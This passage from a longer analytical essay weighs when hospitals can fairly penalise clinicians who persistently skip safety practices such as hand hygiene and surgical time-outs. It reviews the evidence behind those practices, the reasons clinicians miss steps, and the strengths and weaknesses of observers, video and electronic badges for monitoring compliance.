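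In their reply, Wachter and Pronovost also called hand hygiene and similar practices "low-risk." Requiring low risk may be a better safeguard than any of their three criteria. Insulin and beta-blockers act on the patient's body and can kill if the theory behind their use is wrong. If cleaning hands before touching a patient turned out to prevent half as many infections as researchers had thought, hospitals would have wasted some staff time and given some staff sore skin.

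### Hand hygiene

Few people doubt that microbes travel on hands or that cleaning removes most of them, but it is harder to show how many infections a hospital prevents by raising hand hygiene compliance. *Hand hygiene after the COVID-19 pandemic* cites two programs with encouraging results. In China, compliance rose from 69% to 92% over four years, and the share of patients who caught an infection fell from 1.10% to 0.91%. At a Vietnamese maternity and gynecology center, compliance rose from 22% to 75% between 2010 and 2018, and infections fell by more than half.

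Hospitals that launch hand hygiene programs tend to change other things at the same time. In *Not in their hands only*, Jukola and Gadebusch Bondio (2022) report a dispute over the British campaign against MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Some credited hand hygiene with the decline in MRSA, but hospitals had also improved their cleaning and surveillance. MRSA can survive in hospital dust for a year, so a patient can catch it from a badly cleaned room even if everyone who touches her has clean hands.

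The most recent review, *Multimodal Hand Hygiene Interventions and Clinical Healthcare-Associated Infection Outcomes* (Doaga Pruna, Davidescu and colleagues, 2026), found 12 studies of programs that covered whole hospitals or several wards and combined measures such as training, reminders and feedback. Infections generally fell, with the most consistent drops in overall infection rates and in bloodstream infections from central lines, the catheters that run into large veins. Results for MRSA and other specific organisms were mixed. The reviewers judged every study to be at serious or critical risk of bias and rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low. They excluded randomized trials so that they could study programs as hospitals usually run them, so their rating doesn't cover all the evidence on hand hygiene.

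The evidence for hand hygiene is weaker than the "strong and enduring" evidence that Wachter and Pronovost asked for, at least if that means trials like those that overturned tight glucose control. Such a trial would have to compare doctors who clean their hands with doctors who don't, and no ethics committee would approve it. Hand hygiene is sound enough to enforce mainly because the mechanism is well understood, the results point the same way in most places, and the practice does almost no harm.

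The evidence for hand hygiene is good reason to penalize a doctor who hardly ever cleans his hands, but not one who does so 85% of the time. The *WHO Global Research Agenda for Hand Hygiene Improvement in Health Care* lists as an open question how much compliance must rise, from different starting points, to reduce infections appreciably. Until researchers answer it, a hospital that suspends doctors for falling below 90% can't say that they put patients in any more danger than doctors above that threshold.

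In their letter, Dekker and Hugh (2010) pointed to uncertainty in the evidence about when and how hands should be cleaned. This uncertainty matters more for a rule enforced by suspension than for a poster encouraging staff to clean their hands often, because the rule must specify which moments count and what counts as cleaning. A doctor who cleans her hands before examining a patient, then moves a chair beside the bed on her way out and leaves without cleaning them again, has missed one of the WHO's five moments. The case for suspending her over a habit of such omissions is much weaker than if she habitually inserted catheters with unclean hands, because a catheter gives microbes a direct route into the body. A hospital could address much of Dekker and Hugh's objection by limiting penalties to the moments just before a clean procedure and using feedback for the others.

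### The time-out and the surgical checklist

The time-out is also part of the WHO's surgical safety checklist. The team goes through the checklist's 19 items in three pauses: before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Besides the patient's identity and the site, the items include allergies, antibiotics and expected blood loss.

The study that made the checklist famous, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009), appeared a few months before Wachter and Pronovost's paper. It followed about 7,700 patients at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist. The death rate fell by nearly half. The hospitals had volunteered, local teams trained the staff, and there was no comparison group to show what would have happened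 without the checklist.

A much larger test came from Ontario, which from 2010 required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. The hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each one adopted a checklist. Deaths and complications barely changed. The result was compatible with a reduction of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with one as large as Haynes had found.

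Two later studies were more favorable. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, which gave them a proper comparison group. Complications fell sharply, although the overall fall in deaths could have been due to chance. In *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative*, Haynes and colleagues (2017) found that deaths fell at the 14 South Carolina hospitals that completed a voluntary program and rose slightly at the state's other hospitals. Hospitals that finish a demanding program may well be better run in other ways, which would account for some of the difference.

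| Study | How hospitals came to use the checklist | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues (2009) | Eight hospitals volunteered | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 11.0% before, 7.0% after |
| Urbach and colleagues (2014) | 101 hospitals under a provincial reporting requirement | 0.71% before, 0.65% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Haugen and colleagues (2015) | Two hospitals, one specialty after another in random order | 1.6% without, 1.0% with | 19.9% without, 11.5% with |
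| Haynes and colleagues (2017) | 14 hospitals completed a voluntary program | 3.38% before, 2.84% after; other hospitals 3.50% and 3.71% | Not compared |

The gains were largest where surgical teams chose to use the checklist or researchers helped them learn it, and smallest where a government told hospitals to report on it. Ontario's hospitals also had lower death rates to begin with, and three months may have been too short for the habit to form. Even so, enforcing a practice requires evidence about enforcement as well as about the practice. Haynes and Haugen showed what can happen when a team uses the checklist properly, but a surgeon who complies to avoid suspension may use it differently. None of the four studies tested penalties on individuals.

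These studies also provide little evidence about wrong-site surgery, the time-out's main target. In *Incidence, Patterns, and Prevention of Wrong-Site Surgery*, Kwaan and colleagues (2006) used malpractice claims to estimate that surgeons operate on the wrong site about once in 113,000 operations, excluding spine surgery. At that rate, Urbach and colleagues would have expected about one case in the months before the checklist and one in the months after. Even if the true rate is ten times higher, they could not have detected a change. Kwaan and colleagues also examined 13 cases in detail and judged that the standard checks might have prevented eight of them.

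The case for enforcing the time-out depends more on reasoning than on trials. A team that confirms the site aloud will catch some mistakes it would otherwise miss, and the pause takes a minute or two and harms nobody. This seems enough to justify enforcing the short check of patient, procedure and site. A hospital would need evidence about any other checklist item before suspending a surgeon for skipping it.

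### Who decides

Official bodies already require hospitals to ensure that both practices are followed. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, require a time-out that a designated team member starts and that includes everyone who takes part in the procedure from the beginning, including the surgeon. The hospital must document the time-out. According to OR Manager (2025), the goals replaced an earlier set and added no new requirements.

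The Joint Commission requires hospitals to have a hand hygiene program based on guidelines from the WHO or the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with goals for improving compliance. A hospital whose staff clean their hands 70% of the time can meet this requirement if it has such a program. Neither requirement obliges hospitals to penalize individuals. The Joint Commission also wants staff to be able to report system failures without risking retaliation, but says this is compatible with holding people accountable for errors due to negligence.

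The WHO cannot discipline a hospital. According to WHO's *World Hand Hygiene Day 2026* (2026), its target for 2026 is for every country to monitor hand hygiene compliance and give staff feedback, at least in its reference hospitals. The WHO's hand hygiene guidelines for health care date from 2009. The newer *Guidelines on hand hygiene in community settings* (2025) cover homes, public places and institutions outside health care, so they do not settle Dekker and Hugh's questions about hospitals.

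An accreditor's requirement may not be sufficient grounds for a penalty. The Joint Commission, for example, was among the bodies that recommended tight glucose control in 2005. Robbins and Singarajah complained that such bodies accept no responsibility when their recommendations do harm. They suggested that an independent agency approve guidelines and require at least two large randomized trials at multiple hospitals, much as regulators do for new drugs.

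The evidence required to enforce a safety rule should be proportionate to the harm the rule could do if it were wrong. A rule that tells doctors to give a drug would need repeated trials, while a rule that tells them to pause and check the patient's name would need much less. Two large trials would be a sensible requirement for a rule about insulin, but requiring them for every rule would probably prevent penalties for skipping the surgical time-out, since no feasible trial could measure its effect on wrong-site surgery.

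Whoever draws up the list should also hear from the clinicians who would have to follow it. Doctors who resisted tight glucose control published their reasons in medical journals, and later trials bore them out, whereas nobody publishes editorials against hand washing. Open, reasoned dissent among specialists is therefore a good sign that a rule isn't ready for penalties. Dissent alone shouldn't block a rule, though, because some of the doctors who were angry at Pronovost objected to checklists of any kind. A hospital could reasonably ask objectors to name a specific weakness in the evidence and a trial that would show whether they are right, as the glucose skeptics did in 2005.

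## When breaking a rule is a choice

Even in a hospital that has met all of Wachter's conditions, some staff will miss steps, and the case for penalizing them depends on the premise that they choose to. A surgeon who tells his team that he doesn't do time-outs is plainly making a choice. A nurse who walks past the hand gel at the end of a long shift may not have decided anything. A nurse who gives an urgent drug without scanning its barcode because the scanner's battery has died has certainly made a choice, but probably the right one.

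Before treating a missed step as misconduct, a hospital needs to know whether the clinician chose to skip it and whether she had a reasonable alternative.

### Five explanations for a missed step

The same record of omissions can have at least five explanations.

| Explanation | What is happening | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The clinician knows the rule, can follow it and decides not to | He declines even when a colleague reminds him, and others in the same job comply |
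| Habit | He leaves the step out without thinking about it | He complies at once when reminded, then misses the step again another day |
| Drift | The whole group has gradually relaxed its standards | Everyone's compliance has declined together, and new staff learn the shortcut |
| Fatigue | Routine steps slip as he tires | His compliance falls late in the shift and recovers after time off |
| Workaround | The procedure obstructs the work, so he finds another way to do it | Omissions cluster where equipment or supplies fail, and stop when the hospital fixes them |

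These can overlap, since a workaround that lasts long enough becomes a habit. To tell them apart, a hospital needs to know how many omissions there were, when and where they happened, and what colleagues did in the same circumstances.

The easiest way to tell whether a clinician is breaking a rule by choice or out of habit is to remind him of it. Suppose a nurse sees a doctor approach a bed and points out that he hasn't cleaned his hands. He has a bad habit if he apologizes, cleans them and forgets again a few days later, but he is refusing to follow the rule if he says it makes no difference and carries on.

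### Tiredness

The best evidence on fatigue comes from *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015), a study of 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals. Electronic badges recorded whether caregivers used a soap or gel dispenser when entering and leaving patients' rooms. Across 13.7 million opportunities to clean their hands, compliance dropped by an estimated 8.7 percentage points during a typical 12-hour shift. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports average compliance of 43% at the start and 35% at the end. Compliance fell further on busier shifts and was higher after longer breaks between shifts.

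The caregivers knew the guidelines and knew their badges were tracking them, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death*. Milkman said that neither the time of day nor differences between caregivers explained the decline in hand cleaning. The researchers attribute it to tired people protecting the work they see as their main job, such as giving the right drug, and neglecting tasks they see as secondary, such as cleaning their hands.

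Moore, Arbogast and colleagues (2024), in *Drastic hourly changes in hand hygiene workload and performance rates*, found a similar pattern by time of day. Compliance peaked at 50% between 6 and 7 in the morning and was lowest, at about 38%, at 5 in the afternoon. It tended to be lower when staff had more occasions to clean their hands. But the busiest hour was 10 in the morning, seven hours before compliance was lowest, so being rushed at that moment can't be the whole explanation.

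Fatigue during a shift excuses few of the times a nurse fails to clean her hands. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that she may have up to 100 occasions to do so in 12 hours. If her compliance fell steadily from 43% to 35%, she would miss about 61 of those occasions, compared with 57 if she kept up her starting rate. Her growing tiredness would therefore explain about four of the 61.

The other 57 aren't necessarily refusals. Some may reflect tiredness she brought with her, since Dai and colleagues found that compliance fell more steeply in people who had worked longer hours over the previous week. But the length of a shift can't be the main reason for a rate of 43% at its start. The study also provides little evidence about the doctors whom Wachter and Pronovost most wanted to hold to account. Nurses made up 65% of the sample and physicians 4%, according to the American Psychological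 Association's *Hospital Workers Wash Hands Less Frequently Toward End of Shift, Study Finds*.

Dai and colleagues estimated that raising compliance by 8.7 percentage points could prevent up to 70,000 American deaths a year. That figure is hard to believe. It relies on a Swiss finding that each extra point prevents 3.9 infections per 1,000 patients, so 8.7 points would prevent 34. About 50 patients in 1,000 catch an infection in hospital, so two-thirds of all infections would have to disappear even though caregivers still missed about half their hand cleanings.

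### Workarounds

Nurses in many hospitals must scan two barcodes before giving a drug, one on the package and one on the patient's wristband. A computer compares them with the doctor's order and sounds an alert if they don't match. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied the practice at five hospitals by watching nurses, interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings and analyzing the computers' logs.

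Koppel and colleagues found 15 kinds of workaround. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs and supply closets, or wore them on their sleeves, so that they could scan a patient without going to the bedside. Others carried several patients' drugs on one cart, or scanned one package twice instead of scanning two. The researchers traced these workarounds to 31 causes. For example, wristbands got soaked or chewed, computer carts didn't fit through the doors of patients' rooms, and labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode on some packages.

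During one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medications and 4.2% of patients, and had to enter a reason each time. In 60% of the patient overrides that the researchers could classify, the wristband was missing or unreadable, and in another 22% the equipment had failed. Of the nearly 38,000 classified overrides of both kinds, nurses attributed only 47 to scanning being slower or harder than the alternative.

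These reasons show that obstacles were common, but they probably understate impatience. Nurses chose the reasons themselves, in a record their employer kept, and few would admit to their employer that they couldn't be bothered. For more than three-quarters of the medication overrides, they reported only that the barcode wouldn't scan. Koppel and colleagues concluded that none of the workarounds was malicious. That is believable, but few violations are malicious, so it doesn't settle whether any of the workarounds deserved a penalty.

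The bangles are a harder case than the dead battery. A nurse who wears copies of her patients' barcodes as bangles has prepared her shortcut in advance, and she is defeating the check that would catch her giving one patient another's drug. Over a year, the alerts apparently led staff at the four hospitals to change what they were doing 23,828 times. Yet she may have started because her cart wouldn't fit through the door. The hospital can find out by giving her a scanner she can carry. If she stops wearing the bangles, the cart was to blame, but if she is still scanning them a month later, the cart no longer excuses her.

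Hospitals did not solve these problems permanently. A later review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, lists unusable barcodes, inflexible systems and distractions among the barriers to using the technology. In *Toward the modelling of safety violations in healthcare systems*, Catchpole argues more generally that when staff break a policy, the cause is more often a badly designed system than a bad employee. He may well be right about most violations. Wachter and Pronovost could agree, since they wanted hospitals to repair the system first, but Koppel's findings make it harder for a hospital to be sure that it has done so. For example, managers who had checked the scanners but not measured the doorways would have wrongly thought the system was repaired.

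### How a shortcut becomes normal

Drift takes months and affects a whole group. According to the French safety researcher René Amalberti, who built on the work of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, it begins soon after a new rule is introduced. The rule slows the work, but managers keep asking staff to do more. Staff discover that a shortcut saves time, and because the rule left a wide margin of safety, nothing goes wrong. Managers tolerate the shortcut because the work gets done. Colleagues copy it until it becomes normal practice, and then someone takes a further shortcut. In his account, hospitals can't eliminate violations but can manage them by removing needless constraints, encouraging colleagues to check one another and restraining the few individuals who become dangerous.

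Anesthetists at a French military hospital drifted from a rule in much this way in 2004. Their chief asked them to write in each patient's file, the day before surgery, which drugs they planned to use and how they would keep the airway open. Average compliance rose from 62% to 78% in the first weeks and stayed fairly stable for six months, but by twelve months it had fallen almost to its starting level. Of four doctors with individual records, one complied throughout, two complied at first and then lapsed, and one complied poorly all along. The last said he hadn't understood what the rule added. The two who lapsed saw its value but found other work more urgent.

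A manager who checked only at the end of the year would have counted three violators out of four. None was a persistent violator in Wachter and Pronovost's sense, because nobody had reminded or warned them. The rule was also a paperwork requirement without strong evidence behind it, so it was unlikely to qualify for penalties. Still, a hospital should look at how compliance has changed over time, because a sanction aimed at the doctor who never complied would not have dealt with the reasons the other two gave for stopping.

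*The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) describes how staff come to see breaking rules as routine and reasonable. To prevent theft, nurses in one neonatal unit had to call a colleague to the drug cabinet to watch them discard any leftover medicine and confirm it by typing her password. The nurses hated interrupting one another and resented the suspicion, so they shared their passwords and each typed in both.

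Every nurse who used a borrowed password knew the rule and chose to break it, but they would all be excused under the substitution test, because their peers would have done the same. The hospital could resolve this by making a new start. It could ask the nurses what is wrong with the procedure, fix what it can, and tell everyone that it will enforce the rule from a certain date. A nurse who still uses a borrowed password after her colleagues have stopped can no longer use the custom of the unit as an excuse.

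A group that has drifted into breaking rules is unlikely to correct itself. Banja cites a survey of more than 1,700 health professionals who found it "between difficult and impossible" to confront colleagues over problems such as rule-breaking. This reluctance also makes reminders less useful for distinguishing a bad habit from a refusal, because the hospital won't learn which it is if nobody dares to remind a senior surgeon.

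### Between at-risk and reckless behavior

A habitual shortcut usually begins as what Marx calls at-risk behavior. According to *Tools for the investigation of adverse events*, a review of accident investigation methods, many professionals don't regard routine rule-bending as intentional. Recklessness requires conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and each part of that definition is hard to apply to a habit.

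The first question is whether the doctor consciously disregards the risk. A doctor who has been warned knows the risk, but he may sincerely mean to change and still walk past the hand gel the next morning with his mind on the patient. He isn't consciously disregarding anything at that moment. But he now knows he has the habit, and he could tape a note to his stethoscope or ask the nurses to stop him at the door. If he takes no such step after several warnings, he is consciously disregarding the danger of the habit, even if he never thinks about it at the bedside.

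A hospital should judge a doctor's habit of missing hand cleanings as a whole. A doctor who misses fifteen every morning will miss more than 3,000 in a working year. The risk from any one miss is tiny, so if the hospital judged each miss separately, he could object that he had never taken a substantial risk, and hardly anyone who neglects hand hygiene would count as reckless.

People often believe their shortcuts are justified. Banja describes a phlebotomist who broke infection rules by tearing the fingertip off her glove whenever she drew blood from newborns. She said she couldn't feel a baby's vein through the latex and didn't want to stick the baby twice. This was at-risk behavior with a respectable motive. Her belief was a good reason to explain the risk to her and look for thinner gloves. She stopped after her supervisor had confronted her three times. If she had continued, her belief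 would have been a poor excuse, because by then she had heard the case against the shortcut and could have asked for help with the veins.

A sincere belief should protect a clinician from a charge of recklessness only while that belief is reasonable. Otherwise the most arrogant clinicians would be the best protected from discipline, because they are the most certain that they don't need the rule. The glucose skeptics met this standard because they could point to real gaps in the evidence.

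### Knowing the rule and being able to follow it

Aveling and colleagues offer a more practical way to decide whether to hold someone responsible. The person must know the standard, have the job of meeting it, and have enough freedom and resources to do so. These conditions overlap with those Wachter set for hospitals, but they apply to each person individually. A hospital may have trained its staff and stocked its wards and still have a nurse who missed the training or works on a ward where the gel keeps running out.

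Aveling and colleagues tested these ideas in three English hospitals and two in low-income African countries, where they interviewed 126 people and spent more than 660 hours observing. They found that staff often did not know the standards. The African hospitals had too few written protocols, while staff in the English hospitals said they couldn't keep up because there were so many and they changed so often.

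In *Breaking the rules* (2011), Carthey, Walker and colleagues reported that three London hospital trusts had between 192 and 457 policies and guidelines on their internal websites. About 75 applied to the care of a single elderly patient with a broken hip. One medicines policy ran to 122 pages, and other policies covered wearing Crocs in the operating theater and answering the telephone. They judged full compliance "in practice impossible" for a clinical director of anesthesia, who had to keep track of guidance from 21 organizations.

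Hospitals have so many policies that it is unfair to penalize staff for breaking just any of them, but that is a poor excuse for neglecting hand hygiene or the time-out, which every surgeon has heard of. Carthey and colleagues argue that the constant flow of guidance also weakens the important rules, because staff stop distinguishing them from the trivial ones. Wachter and Pronovost's short list of enforceable practices would help if hospitals also dropped some of their other policies.

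The second condition, being responsible for the task, matters most when several people share it. If no one is assigned to start the time-out, the surgeon can say he was waiting for the nurse. The third condition is unmet more often than managers may suppose, even in rich countries. At one of the English hospitals, the anesthetists had only one laryngoscope, a tool for guiding a breathing tube, and it was too big for the child they were treating.

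Aveling and colleagues also saw real shortages turn into excuses. A junior doctor at one of the African hospitals delayed a very sick baby's antibiotics for hours. He said first that the parents hadn't brought them, then that the drugs were out of stock. A senior doctor found them nearby within minutes. The junior had barely looked, because everyone there took it for granted that nothing was ever available. He could have met the standard, but he had learned from experience to assume he couldn't. That doesn't clear him, but it is a reason to deal with him less harshly than with someone who didn't care.

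In another case, a doctor was clearly responsible. Twin babies died of sepsis after he failed to turn up for his Sunday duty. At the meeting to review the deaths, the senior doctor said, "The system may have problems, but you must do your part." Aveling and colleagues agreed that such failures are blameworthy and that sanctions for them are essential. They found that cases at either extreme were easy to judge, but that far more fell in between, where people had some room to act better but strong local habits discouraged it.

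At one of the African hospitals, accreditation required a surgical checklist, but no one was assigned to monitor its use, and nurses couldn't challenge the doctors. The hospital eventually gave up the checklist. Wachter and Pronovost would expect this when nobody enforces a rule, but the case doesn't show that penalties would have kept the checklist in use. Assigning someone to monitor it, or giving nurses the authority to object, might have been enough.

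### Levitt against Dekker and Leveson

Philip Levitt, a retired neurosurgeon, took a harder line in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2014, arguing that the profession had trusted a systems approach that did not address medical harm. Dekker and Nancy Leveson, an engineer who works on the safety of complex technology, replied in *The systems approach to medicine* that critics like Levitt confused the systems approach with making everyone follow standard procedures, and with blaming the system so that no individual has to answer for anything.

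They argue that every part of a system has its own responsibilities. A surgeon must operate safely, and somebody else must make sure she has the staff and equipment to do it. They describe a New Zealand surgeon who was prosecuted over several patients' deaths. He had been operating with medical students as assistants because the hospital had no competent assistants available. They argue that most surgeons would have struggled there, so prosecuting him solved nothing. They also point out that airlines train and test pilots throughout their careers and remove those who fall short, rather than leaving competence to a pilot's conscience.

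Levitt wasn't persuaded, and replied in *Challenging the systems approach* that in practice the systems approach is inseparable from checklists, protocols and rules, and that it alone had guided the profession's efforts since *To Err is Human*. He also wrote in the title that rates of harm were not improving. Dekker and Leveson titled their answer *The bad apple theory won't work*.

Much of this dispute is about terminology. Levitt was judging the systems approach as hospitals had applied it, while Dekker and Leveson were defending it as engineers understand it. They compared his reasoning to giving a patient a weak treatment and concluding that the disease is incurable. The comparison is fair, but it makes the systems approach very hard to test, because its supporters can blame any disappointing result on hospitals' failure to apply it properly. Levitt's evidence of a flat rate of harm doesn't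 show that undisciplined doctors are responsible, because the rate could stay constant for many reasons.

The two sides were closer on accountability than the titles suggest. Dekker and Leveson approve of a system that removes incompetent pilots, and such a system holds individuals to account. Nothing in their position prevents a hospital from suspending a surgeon who refuses time-outs, although they would insist on first asking why he refuses, and they call blame "the enemy of safety." They argue that if most surgeons would have failed in the New Zealand surgeon's position, the position was at fault. That reasoning even points toward individual accountability in some cases. When nine surgeons do their time-outs and a tenth in the same operating rooms won't, the hospital has good reason to look at the tenth.

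### Four cases

A nurse often skips hand washing because she dislikes the soap. If it cracks her skin, washing up to 100 times a shift would hurt, and the hospital has left an obstacle in place. If she only dislikes the smell, she is putting a minor annoyance ahead of her patients. The hospital doesn't need to know which is true before offering her a different soap or a gel. If she then starts cleaning her hands, the problem is solved at very little cost. If she still doesn't after choosing a product she likes and receiving reminders and a warning, she meets all three of Aveling's conditions and is a persistent violator.

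Another nurse, in the eleventh hour of her shift, misses a hand cleaning she would have done earlier in the day. To judge whether fatigue is the cause, the hospital can compare her compliance with her own record earlier that day and with her colleagues' records at the same hour. If she normally complies 90% of the time and drops to 80%, fatigue is a likely explanation, and suspending her would leave the next nurse just as tired. Dai suggested reminding staff near the end of their shifts, and the hospital could also allow longer breaks between shifts. If she complies 20% of the time early in her shift and 12% near the end, fatigue explains little of her noncompliance.

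The surgeon who refuses time-outs is the clearest candidate for a penalty. He knows the rule, and he controls the minute or two it takes, since the operation can't properly begin without him. Tiredness and faulty equipment don't explain a refusal he repeats on quiet mornings when the team is ready. The hospital should still ask for his reasons once, in case the consent forms are always late or the team has stretched a short check to ten minutes. If his reason is that he has never operated on the wrong side, he is relying on the rarity of the mistake, and if he keeps refusing after further warnings, it would be hard to call his conduct anything but reckless.

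Eng and Schweikart discuss the most difficult case, that of the Tennessee nurse RaDonda Vaught. In December 2017, she typed the first two letters of a sedative's brand name into the dispensing cabinet. When the sedative didn't come up, she used the override function and took out a paralyzing drug instead, and the patient died. In March 2022, a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

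The verdict does not distinguish between the different parts of her conduct. She used the override deliberately, but she said that nurses at the hospital did so every day, which makes it a workaround or a case of drift. Picking the wrong drug was a slip. Her failure to register the cabinet's warnings is the hardest part to classify, and Eng and Schweikart's two readings of the case differ on it.

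Prosecutors had charged her with reckless homicide, which in Tennessee requires that a person was aware of the risk and consciously disregarded it. The jury convicted her of the lesser offense, which requires only that she should have been aware of it. The usual version of Marx's scheme has no separate category for this. It treats failing to notice a danger, however obvious, as human error that calls for consolation. Marx's 2001 version did have a separate label for negligent conduct.

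Wachter and Pronovost's proposal would not have applied to her either, at least by her own account of the ward. If nurses overrode the cabinet daily and nobody objected, the hospital had never warned her to stop, so under the proposal it could not have suspended her for the override, let alone asked for a prosecution.

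## Proving that a clinician persistently breaks a rule

Before a hospital warns or suspends a doctor over hand hygiene, it needs a record of what he does, and nobody keeps one for most of his working day. Dekker and Hugh asked in their letter who would report the violations. Wachter and Pronovost replied that colleagues could do some of the auditing, but that it was human nature to avoid "ratting out" each other, particularly when penalties were at stake. They wanted stronger methods and suggested video surveillance, unannounced, secret monitoring by hospital staff, and computerized triggers, which automatically search for signs of trouble such as an operation with no time-out on record.

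Secret monitoring is in tension with Wachter's condition that auditing be transparent. A hospital could reduce this tension by telling staff that it monitors them in secret, how it scores them and who sees the results, but not when the monitoring takes place.

Time-outs are much easier to audit than hand hygiene. A surgeon who operates five times a week has several witnesses each time, so a hospital could check every case. Hand cleaning comes up dozens of times a shift, often with no colleague in the room. A nurse who is afraid of the surgeon may tick the box for a time-out that never happened, but an auditor who drops in on a few operations has a good chance of finding out.

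### How people behave when someone is watching

People tend to follow a rule more closely when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, measured this effect in an intensive care unit at a German teaching hospital, where every gel dispenser sent a wireless signal when pressed. On ten weekday mornings, a trained student stood openly in selected rooms and noted whether staff cleaned their hands at the WHO's five moments, which they did 70% of the time. Between 7 and 8 a.m., staff used the dispensers 2.56 times per patient when the student was there and 1.37 times on other mornings, and the extra cleaning stopped as soon as the student left.

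Rahe and colleagues estimate that compliance without an observer was about 53%. They also report 3.9 cleanings per patient per hour with the student present and 2.6 without, which would put unobserved compliance nearer 47%. A hygiene specialist whom the staff knew well had recorded compliance of 80 to 85% in the same unit for years.

*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports a similar gap at a hospital in São Paulo, where a single infrared system recorded 70.6% compliance while a human observer was in the room and 40.3% when no observer was present. *Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence* reports no such gap in Iranian intensive care units, where adherence was 58.4% under open observation and 60.3% under covert observation.

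Rahe and colleagues conclude that staff knew exactly what to do and didn't do it when nobody was looking. They may be right, but being watched by a student with a clipboard also reminds people what to do, so the result would be the same if staff were forgetting.

Open observation makes it hard to catch a doctor who cleans his hands only when he is watched. But it provides strong evidence against a doctor who repeatedly walks past the gel in full view of an auditor, because the auditor's presence was itself a reminder to use it.

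### Observers, cameras and badges

| Method | What it records | What it misses | Cost in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open observer | All five moments, and what else was going on | Behavior when nobody is watching | Low, since staff can ask what the observer saw |
| Covert observer | Behavior closer to normal | Anything behind a curtain or closed door | High if staff learn that a colleague has been keeping notes on them |
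| Video | Whatever is in the frame, for anyone to check later | Anything off camera | High, since cameras also film patients |
| Electronic badge | Room entries, exits and dispenser use on every shift | Most of what happens at the bedside | High if the badge makes mistakes or staff resent being tracked |

Staff soon recognize covert observers. Some hospitals recruit students to observe. *Compliance of Health Care Workers with Hand Hygiene Practices* (Pan, Tien and colleagues, 2013) describes one such program at National Taiwan University Hospital. But an infection specialist quoted in *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* said staff worked out who the students were after about a month. At another hospital, a nurse who saw the auditors arrive would warn the doctors on their rounds to wash their hands.

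The auditors in that study thought the recorded rates were too high, while clinicians worried that auditors often couldn't see them cleaning their hands. Both may have been right. The clinicians' concern matters more once penalties are involved, because auditors record a cleaning they don't see as a miss.

Video would let a doctor and his accuser look at the same evidence, but somebody has to watch the footage. *Infection control at an urban hospital in Manila, Philippines* describes a hospital that filmed staff entering and leaving patients' rooms. Infection control nurses often reviewed the film, but several doctors and nurses believed that nobody did, because they rarely heard about the results. *IoT‐Based Hand Hygiene Compliance Monitoring System and Validation of Its Effectiveness* reports that engineers designing a monitoring system for a Taiwanese hospital rejected cameras because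 they might record faces in intensive care. The engineers also rejected badges and bracelets, which they thought would interfere with the work.

Badges collect far more data than any observer could, but the data can be badly wrong. Pineles found in *Accuracy of a radiofrequency identification (RFID) badge system to monitor hand hygiene* that one system worked well in a simulation but missed almost half of hand cleanings on real wards. It also detected only about half of the times that staff entered or left a room.

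Levin, Razon and colleagues (2019), in *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system*, tested bracelets that vibrated when the wearer missed a cleaning. Over 44 hours, a human observer counted 613 occasions for hand hygiene and 487 cleanings, while the bracelets registered 372 occasions and 330 cleanings. The bracelets' weekly compliance rates were almost uncorrelated with the observer's (0.03). Staff were enthusiastic at first but soon noticed the mistakes. They told the researchers that if the hospital was going to score them, they had a right to an accurate score. The unit eventually removed the system.

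Newer badges that monitor hand hygiene are more accurate. Patel, Steele and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a Badge-Based Automated Hand Hygiene Monitoring System*, compared one with human observers and found it 91% accurate overall, and 84 to 87% accurate in two intensive care units. That is accurate enough to identify a nurse who hardly ever cleans her hands, but not to distinguish one who complies 85% of the time from one who complies 90%.

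Badges that track doorways and dispensers can't detect whether a doctor touched the bed rail between cleaning his hands and inserting a catheter, and making them more accurate wouldn't change that. The case for a penalty is strongest for lapses just before a clean procedure like this one, so a hospital that relied on badges would mostly collect evidence about less dangerous omissions.

Staff can also defeat the system. *Healthcare staff perceptions of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* (Elliott, Fetibegovic and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of employees at a New York teaching hospital a year after it introduced badges. Among the 669 respondents who wore a badge or worked where the system was in use, 48% didn't think it recorded hand cleaning accurately, and 37% had a negative view of it. Some worried that managers could follow their movements. Some left their badges off, and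 others removed or relocated the sensors. Only 13.5% of employees completed the survey, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But none of this was a response to suspensions, which would give persistent violators a much stronger reason not to wear their badges.

### What happened when hospitals tracked individuals

In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues studied how tracking affects behavior over several years. More than 5,200 caregivers in 71 units at 42 American hospitals wore badges like those in Dai's study of fatigue. According to UCLA Anderson Review, dispenser use rose from 28.4 times a day per bed in the 17 days before tracking began to 46 at launch. It kept rising until month 20, then fell back to the first month's level by the end of three years. Staff without badges showed no change. The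 units also started at different times over three years, so a general campaign or trend is unlikely to have caused the jump.

Tracking improved compliance more in units where it was already higher.

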